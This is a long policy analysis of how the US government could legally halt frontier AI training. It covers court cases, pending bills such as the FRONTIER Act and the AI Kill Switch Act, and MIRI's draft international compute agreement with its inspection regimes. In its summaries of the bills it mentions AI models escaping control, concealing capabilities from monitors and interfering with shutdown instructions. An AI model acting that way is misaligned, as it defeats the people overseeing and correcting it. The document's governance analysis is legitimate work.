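Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after their contract dispute of February 2026. The government based the designation on two procurement laws that let officials exclude a supplier when they see a risk that an adversary could sabotage or subvert the systems the government is buying. Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

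Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but the two laws are much narrower. They cover what the government buys and what its contractors use in their government work. A designated company may keep selling to everyone else, and neither law restricts what it trains.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes for review. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's instruction to the agencies. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment, and had probably denied it a fair process. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued, leaving it in force. The court gave more weight to the military's control over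 its AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. It scheduled argument for 19 May.

A designation could help enforce a halt only by adding to the consequences of defying the government. Even that would require evidence of a danger from an adversary, because the laws do not address developers who build something dangerous on their own. The case is more useful as a warning that a president who ordered one company to stop training soon after a public quarrel with it would give the company grounds for a retaliation claim.

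### The tariff ruling and major questions

Courts would probably apply the major questions doctrine to any halt by executive order. The doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress, and it also threatens a training ban under the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, of 20 February 2026. Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from most of the world, citing the president's power under the statute to "regulate" imports. The Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports did not include the power to tax them.

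The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts applied the major questions doctrine, and only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Brett Kavanaugh argued for them that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

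A ban on training would raise many of the same suspicions as the tariffs did. It would affect companies worth trillions of dollars, and it would rest on general words in an old statute that no previous president had used this way. A company's lawyers would also cite Roberts's refusal to make an exception for emergencies.

The government could answer that tariffs are a special case. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and IEEPA mentions prohibitions but not taxes or tariffs. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Defense Production Act likewise provide for orders to stop using a facility. On this view, these statutes are designed for measures such as bans, and only applying one to the AI industry would be new.

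That answer would work better for a halt that carried out an international agreement. If the United States and China had agreed to stop large training runs and the president was enforcing the agreement at home, the three dissenters would have reason to see the halt as foreign affairs, and the government would need to persuade two more justices that the statute's words covered it. A unilateral ban on domestic research would lose much of that advantage.

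### The steel seizure

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman within eight weeks. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* is still the leading case on what a president may do without Congress.

Courts now mostly use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president has the most power when acting with Congress's authorisation and the least when acting against its wishes. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, whether the president has it tends to depend on events. A president who ordered a halt under a statute that clearly allowed it would be in the strongest position. If a court decided that the statute did not cover training, the president would be in one of the two weaker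 positions.

The Defense Production Act was in force in 1952 and then included a procedure for seizing property. Truman's lawyers did not use it, calling it too cumbersome for the crisis. That counted against them, because Truman had bypassed a procedure Congress had provided for doing roughly what he wanted. The justices also noted that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

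AI companies could make a similar point about the bills in Congress. If lawmakers spent 2026 debating whether to let the government block dangerous models and passed nothing, the companies could argue that the president did not already have that power. The government would reply that bills fail for many reasons, including lack of time, and that judges usually give failed bills little weight. It could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's suspension of private claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements, though presidents have no comparable history of stopping research.

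### Whether training is speech

Federal appeals courts have held since about 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer code to some extent, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that the amendment also protects the training of a model that produces language. They might compare a limit on compute to a limit on a newspaper's supplies, citing the Supreme Court's 1983 decision to strike down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used.

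The government would describe training as conduct. A cap on training operations applies equally whether the model will write poetry or design proteins, and the government's concern would be what the model can do. Courts are more lenient towards such rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than that program, since no human writes them and hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading them.

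The companies' argument would become much stronger if officials also tried to stop researchers from publishing training methods. That would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. A judge did temporarily stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A halt that limited only large training runs would be easier to defend, though researchers could still publish cheaper ways to train models.

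### Compensation

AI companies could also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The owners of gold mines that the government closed in 1942 tried this and lost. If a halt completely idled a cluster of 100,000 chips that could each have earned $2 an hour, the owner would lose about $1.75 billion a year.

Few owners would lose that much, because they could still run existing models, and this is the government's best argument for paying nothing. It could also cite *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

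A compensation claim is also unlikely to stop a halt. When an owner can sue the federal government for money, courts will not normally block the government's action to prevent a taking. The companies could win years later, and taxpayers would pay the compensation. A president might even welcome that arrangement, since a promise to pay would give the companies one less reason to fight.

### How far judges would defer

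Judges are reluctant to overrule officials on national security, particularly at the start of a case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court removed limits on Navy sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales, relying heavily on officers' statements that the limits would harm readiness. If AI companies asked a judge to suspend a halt, a government with alarming test results could make a similar argument, and could add that what the companies wanted to do could not be undone.

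This deference mostly concerns facts and predictions. A judge may accept the government's word that a model is dangerous and still decide that Congress never gave the government the power to stop the training. The government must also give a company some form of hearing, even in national security cases. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms near a Navy site had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The Anthropic letter of June 2026 would have been vulnerable on this ground because it gave no reasons.

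TikTok's later history suggests that a statute would help considerably. After courts blocked Trump's emergency order, Congress passed a law in 2024 that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025, deferring to Congress's judgement about the security risk. If Congress passed a similar law authorizing an AI halt, the halt would no longer face serious objections under the major questions doctrine or *Youngstown*, although speech and compensation claims would remain.

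### Bills that would let the government stop a model

By early December 2026 Congress had three main bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds the same basic design in all three: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. The bills differ considerably in what they would let officials stop.

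#### The FRONTIER Act

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Development would include training, and internal use would cover labs that sell nothing, which export controls can barely reach.

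The secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident would have to involve help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

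In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days before completing that finding. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to federal court in Washington. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

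The bill's July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026) addresses some ways around an order. An order against one model would normally also cover versions made from it by further training, and new models trained largely on its outputs or weights. It would bind the company's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the company.

These powers suit an emergency at one company better than an industry-wide halt. Each order must name a developer and its models, so stopping five companies would take five sets of findings. Keeping one company stopped for two years would take a provisional order, a final order and seven renewals. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company ordered to stop a completely new training run after 5 × 10²⁵ operations could argue that no frontier model existed yet.

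Another clause in the July version would make this section the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Presidents could no longer use the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or an export-control letter for that purpose. Replacing several legally doubtful powers with one sound one would probably help with a short emergency stop, but it could make a longer halt harder if the danger was serious without being imminent.

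The regulator would start from almost nothing. The bill gives many duties to a new under secretary for AI security, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes the post in a single line of its definitions.

#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Democratic senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does informally. Licensing would let the government reliably block the release of a product, but a developer could still train a stronger model and wait to release it.

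The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, deals more directly with training. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

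The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the "inputs" to developing them. Training compute is such an input, so CAISI could in principle set a ceiling and enforce a halt above it. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research.

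The secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If a president signed it in March 2027, CAISI could not use most of its new powers until September 2028. CAISI would need some of that time to hire people, since its present staff is too small to fill offices at every frontier developer. Developers could also use the delay to finish larger training runs.

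#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill on 23 July (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to act once a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would work through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model concealing its capabilities from a monitoring system or interfering with an instruction to shut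 it down, unless this happens in structured testing.

A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year, a significant sum even for a large developer.

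The listed measures all concern running or using a model. A secretary might argue that the list only gives examples and order a company to stop training too, but a court could easily disagree. The order would also require the company to preserve the weights, so the company could restart the model later.

The law would apply only if the company offers the model to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and only if the computing used to develop the model is worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At $2 an hour per chip, the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 87 days would cost about $84 million, so the law would not cover it. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy a larger run, though the secretary would have to update the definitions every year.

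#### Amodei's outline

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic asked for a government power to stop or discourage companies from releasing models that could well cause a catastrophe. By November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

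Amodei opposes a general pause, and this waiting period would slow development. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, and all work on the next one depended on the newest model, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months. The real delay would be shorter, because the company could keep working with its older models. A power to block risky training could restrict development much more, depending on how Congress defined "risky".

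The table compares the five proposals. The row for the FRONTIER Act describes the July version.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who decides | Checks on the decision | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Training, release and internal use of a named model | Commerce secretary | Written finding, hearing, then federal courts | When the secretary serves an order; 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
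| MONITOR Act | Release | New Commerce Department regulator | Private organisations test the model | Before each release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release; also training, through limits on development | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Government evaluators test the model | Emergency orders almost at once; most of the rest after 18 months |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation and users' access | Homeland security secretary | Reconsideration in five days, then the federal appeals court | After an incident; rules due 90 days after enactment |
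| Amodei's outline | Risky training; early use of a stronger model in AI research | The government | Risk assessments and outside testing | Before risky training; for 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor |

### The bills' prospects

None of these proposals was law in early December. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte, who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version. The SAFE AI Act draft, which Maloy supports, is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican sponsor.

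Congress drafted AI bills faster than it voted on them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act was introduced seven weeks after the discussion draft it came from, the Great American AI Act. But by mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills and none had reached the floor, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill.

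Unlike proposals from the summer, none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have prevented states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would also have overridden state AI laws, in return for a federal duty of care and a power to block models. Dropping the override removes the feature that had turned most Democrats against the Great American AI Act, but it also takes away something the industry wanted in exchange for accepting regulation.

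Any bill that has not passed by early January 2027 will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress after large gains in the midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises AI companies to expect more congressional oversight and to prepare for inquiries early in the new year. Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, but they cannot make law that way. Trump said in September that existing laws were enough. He could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

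### Whether the bills would entrench large companies

Critics say that rules like these protect the companies already ahead. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors, lawyers and months of waiting, while a new competitor might run out of money before its first approval.

Most of the proposals try to deal with this by exempting smaller companies. The July FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic's June proposal covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting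 smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

These exemptions address the complaint about paperwork fairly well. They do less about the effect of a halt itself, which would stop a rival from training a model as good as the leaders' while the leaders kept selling theirs. The government could reduce that advantage by limiting how the leading companies used their strongest models, or by making them license those models to competitors, but none of the five proposals focuses on either measure.

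Exemptions based on revenue also create a gap in enforcement. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and no sales could afford a run well above 10²⁶ operations, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it. The emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act would cover it, because they depend on compute and apply to developers of any size. A ban on such runs would need to work the same way to enforce a halt, even if Congress kept the audits and fees for the largest companies.

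## Enforcing a halt in other countries

A US law or emergency order would bind American companies and, through export controls, foreign ones that need American technology. A Chinese developer that already had enough chips could carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would catch up in a couple of years if China paused too but other countries did not.

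Six months is much less than the 2.3 years in the earlier example, which concerned China's total computing capacity rather than a single model. Chinese developers would probably need longer to move well past the best American model, partly because they would have no newer American models to learn from. But China may not be far behind in the areas that worry officials most. Klare quotes a former Pentagon official, Michael Sulmeyer, who thinks China may be closer to building its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

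A US-only halt might therefore provide a few months for negotiation, but little lasting protection. An international halt would last longer but require more of the US government, which would have to stop its own companies, let foreign inspectors confirm that it had done so, and help find violations elsewhere.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. In its *Summary* (2026) of their proposal, MIRI argues that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The proposal is the most detailed so far. Like an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), it borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

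The United States and China would form an executive council, which other countries could join later. The council would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and update the limits, and either country could veto its decisions.

The agreement would divide training runs by size:

- Countries would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to show the technical body its training code and data.
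- Smaller runs would need no approval.
- For models that existed before the agreement, including those with published weights, countries would ban further training above 10²³ operations.

The ban's limit would be a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a dangerous model.

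They also expected training to become more efficient. They cite one estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took about 8 × 10²⁵. The agreement would therefore also ban research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

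### Finding and monitoring the chips

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. The cluster's owner could keep the chips and use them to run existing models. Each country would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and normally give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

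If the world has the equivalent of 20 million H100s, they could in theory form 1.25 million clusters of about this size. But most AI chips are in large data centres, so inspectors would begin there. The table gives the proposed timetable, assuming chips run at 50% utilisation on 8-bit numbers.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When officials should have found it | Usefulness of satellite images |
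|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Limited |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Little or none |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Little or none |

An operator could break the limit in an afternoon on one of the largest clusters, so occasional visits would be useless. Inspectors would monitor declared sites continuously, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun samples of an operator's declared work and compare the results.

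Another option is to slow the connections between chips, since training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections than answering users did. Slower connections would probably be less effective against reinforcement learning, because much of it is generating text. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement could rarely buy them. These controls depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. China claims the island, so Taiwan could not easily sign as a state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

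### Suspected violations

A country that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approved the request, the host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, the council decides on challenge inspections by consensus, so China and the United States, where inspections matter most, could each veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it.

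If a country broke the agreement, the others could impose sanctions, restrict trade and deny visas. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the council would review the action. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, so an attack on a Chinese data centre would carry a much greater risk of war, even if China had promised in advance not to treat it as a provocation.

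The US government is much better equipped to punish foreign violators than to prove its own compliance.

| Part of the agreement | US body that could do it now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ban large training runs | None with clear authority; BIS might try a Defense Production Act order | No statute clearly covers training |
| Approve medium-sized runs | None; CAISI has some of the expertise | No right to see code and data |
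| Register chip clusters | BIS, through compulsory surveys | Too few staff, especially for small clusters |
| Move chips to declared sites | None | Owners would sue, and might be owed compensation |
| Track new chips | BIS, for exports | No system for domestic sales |
| Monitor what chips are doing | None | Immature technology and no inspectors |
| Restrict research | None for AI; the Energy Department does this for nuclear weapons | The First Amendment |
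| Escort foreign inspectors | BIS, for chemical and some nuclear sites | No authority over data centres |
| Impose sanctions, trade limits and visa bans | Treasury, BIS and the State Department | Needs allies' support to work well |
| Sabotage or attack a foreign project | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Risk of war |

### How BIS handles treaty inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, also escorts foreign inspectors around American factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans chemical weapons and requires companies that make or use certain chemicals to declare their activities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check those declarations. BIS manages the visits, except at sites that the Defense and Energy departments own or lease.

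The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* describes the procedure:

1. The OPCW notifies the State Department, which notifies the company in writing. BIS asks the company to consent. If it refuses, BIS seeks a warrant.
2. A BIS team can come early to help the company prepare its records and protect its secrets.
3. The company briefs the inspectors for up to three hours. They then tour the site and examine equipment and records.
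4. The inspectors normally have 24 hours at plants that make common industrial chemicals and 96 hours at plants that handle more dangerous ones. The few sites that make the most dangerous chemicals have no fixed limit for a first inspection.
5. The inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with BIS and the company. The OPCW sends its final report about two weeks after the team gets home.

At plants in the 96-hour group, inspectors ask for a material balance covering the previous three years and the current year. For production, according to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the opening stock plus the amount produced should equal the amount transferred plus the closing stock. The company has to explain any difference.

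According to its *FY 2022 Annual Report*, BIS hosted ten chemical inspections that year and sent the OPCW 518 declarations and reports from American companies. The pandemic was still disrupting inspections, so a normal year might have more.

BIS has a similar but lighter role under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA information about civilian nuclear work. BIS collects declarations on activities such as uranium mining and making specialised equipment. In 2022 its annual submission contained 257 changes and new activities, and its quarterly reports covered 479 exports. The rule on *Complementary access* in the Code of Federal Regulations allows the IAEA to visit declared places, and others if the US government agrees. BIS guidance calls these visits "not routine".

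These programmes show that foreign inspectors can work in American companies without causing much trouble. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) knew of no reported loss of business secrets since industry inspections began in May 2000. But they began three years after the United States ratified the convention, and Congress took 18 months to pass the law implementing it. MIRI's proposal would allow 120 days to register every chip cluster.

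### Adapting the system to data centres

BIS could reuse the basic arrangement of company declarations, a government escort and a warrant if the owner refuses. It would also need several major changes and a statute covering data centres.

The most obvious difference between inspecting a chemical plant and a data centre is how long inspectors need to stay. A 24-hour visit can reveal a great deal about a chemical plant because its tanks, pipes and residues are hard to remove. A data centre's operator can stop a forbidden run before inspectors arrive and restart it after they leave, so inspectors would need reliable logs of past work, and probably a permanent presence.

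Protecting secrets would be harder too. BIS advises chemical companies to cover sensitive equipment and log off their computers during inspections. At a data centre, inspectors would need to examine the computers themselves. They would have to confirm what a program was doing without copying the training data, customers' messages or model weights. American developers would worry about Chinese inspectors stealing their methods, a risk Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

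The government would need far more inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant. If three quarters of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the country could have up to 1,500 sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Two inspectors per site would mean up to 3,000 people, about seven times BIS's workforce in April 2026. The number of sites is probably lower because many data centres are much bigger, but smaller clusters would add to the total.

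Congress would also have to reconsider the exceptions. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* lets the president refuse a chemical inspection that might threaten national security. For nuclear declarations, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Additional Protocol* site lists Energy, Defense, State and CIA locations separately from the activities BIS regulates. If an AI agreement had similar exceptions, either country could move a forbidden project to a military base. MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites but would not exempt them.

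### Nuclear laboratories and intelligence agencies

The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have spent decades working on how an inspector checking a disarmament treaty could confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it works. They have developed "information barriers", devices that take sensitive measurements and show the inspector only a yes or no. Engineers could try to build similar devices for data centres, which would confirm that a cluster was not training a large model and reveal nothing else. Los Alamos National Laboratory has also trained IAEA inspectors for decades.

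The department could also help with research limits. Its National Nuclear Security Administration helps decide which nuclear information must stay secret, even when a private researcher discovers it. Scher and colleagues see this as a model for an office that would tell AI researchers what they may work on. The comparison has limits, because nuclear weapons research mostly takes place in government laboratories, while AI researchers work in companies and universities and publish much of what they find. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional. The government laboratories also own large computing clusters, which inspectors would have to check.

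Intelligence agencies would mainly look for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think the agencies could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so the chips would need about 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Satellites can spot the substations and waste heat. A government might hide a cluster at another site that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so inspectors would visit such sites as well.

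Finding smaller clusters would require sales records, intercepted messages and informants. Under the draft, countries would offer asylum to people who reported violations. The CIA has had a version of this power since 1949, when Congress let it bring up to 100 defectors a year into the country with their immediate families.

American agencies could pass their findings to the technical body, but they might hesitate to reveal how they obtained them. Other governments would want to see the evidence before supporting sanctions or an attack, particularly after the United States wrongly claimed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies would also need to look for hidden projects at home, where the law restricts what they may do. The FBI and BIS would do most of that work.

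### Diplomacy in 2026

Governments did not negotiate a halt in 2026, but the US and Chinese governments agreed at a Beijing summit in May to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

Washington had narrow aims for its AI safety talks with China. It wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

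China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and described them as part of wider trade consultations. The link to trade could make AI safety easier to discuss, but it could also leave the talks vulnerable to the next dispute over tariffs or chips. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) reported that within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel and scheduled another round for November.

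Scher and colleagues describe six stages on the way to safe superintelligence. The second includes secure communication channels, and the third includes negotiations on a training ban. The September agreement is therefore an early step in their proposal, though neither government has committed to the rest. In a conference version of the proposal that July, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) still saw no political will for a halt.

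On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A halt would need many of the same tools. The signatures also suggest that some of the people best able to build those tools, or to report a secret project, would be willing to do so.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

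Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN could give smaller countries a say in such a framework, but it could not impose one on the United States or China, since both can veto binding measures in the Security Council.

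### Whether China would accept inspections or cheat

Many people doubt that China would let American inspectors into its data centres, or obey the limits if it did. The two governments distrust each other, and American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of stealing AI technology. Nobody knows how many chips China has. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025, which could make it easy to leave some off a register.

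China would have the same doubts about the United States, which has more chips and more experienced developers. Inspections would reassure both countries. After the START treaty took effect in 1994, the United States, Russia and other former Soviet states accepted hundreds of inspections of their nuclear forces, although Washington and Moscow did not trust each other. China has also accepted OPCW inspections of its chemical industry. But AI inspections would be much more intrusive, and the Soviet Union signed START in 1991 only after decades of arms control talks.

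The United States might itself refuse inspections. In 2001, talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. BIS defends that decision in its 2022 report, arguing that the inspections would have put national security and business secrets at risk without increasing confidence that countries were complying. American AI companies would make much the same case against Chinese inspectors.

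Scher and colleagues also argue that cheating would make little sense if leaders believed that superintelligence would kill everyone. This argument is persuasive only if leaders on both sides hold that belief with some confidence. A government that thought the danger was exaggerated, or that its own scientists could control a superintelligence, would see a large advantage in continuing secretly.

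The agreement therefore depends on how large a project a country could hide. Under the proposal's assumptions, 1,000 secret H100s would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. A cluster of 5,000 would take about eight months, and Scher and colleagues do not expect intelligence agencies to reliably find data centres that small. Inspectors would need sales records and informants as well as satellites, and governments would have to stop researchers from finding ways to train models with less computing power.

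Even so, a secret project would progress more slowly than developers in an open race. It would have a small fraction of the chips that leading developers use now, and its managers would have to keep every engineer, supplier and electrician quiet. A halt could still be worthwhile if it reduced dozens of large projects to one or two small ones, though less so if a small project could produce superintelligence.

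The proposal's technical case has weakened since Scher and colleagues wrote it. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Developers now use models in their own research, so inspectors might also have to check what finished models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

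Scher and colleagues propose that the two governments test the monitoring methods during negotiations, before agreeing to any limit. Each country could let the other's experts install monitoring equipment in an ordinary commercial data centre, have the operator try to hide a training run, and see whether the experts detect it.

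## How much a halt would depend on these institutions

No US agency could take part in such a trial today, because none has the equipment, staff or legal right to monitor a commercial data centre. People who have thought seriously about a halt disagree over how much these gaps matter. Some expect a determined government to fill them within weeks, while others think they would cause any halt order to fail within months. A third group doubts that bodies built to help American AI compete would ever restrain it, and a fourth would prefer that no president had such powers ready to use.

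### The case for political will

The most optimistic view is that a halt mainly requires a president or Congress that wants one badly enough. This view assumes that officials can find the main targets, companies will obey, the law is broad enough or Congress can quickly change it, and the government can borrow whatever expertise it lacks.

The main targets would be fairly easy to find. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, points out that satellites can spot large AI data centres. The website accompanies a book that calls for a worldwide halt. A president could begin with the handful of well-known developers.

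The June 2026 letter somewhat supports the claim about obedience, since Anthropic disagreed with the letter but still complied within hours. But complying hurt the company far less than a halt would.

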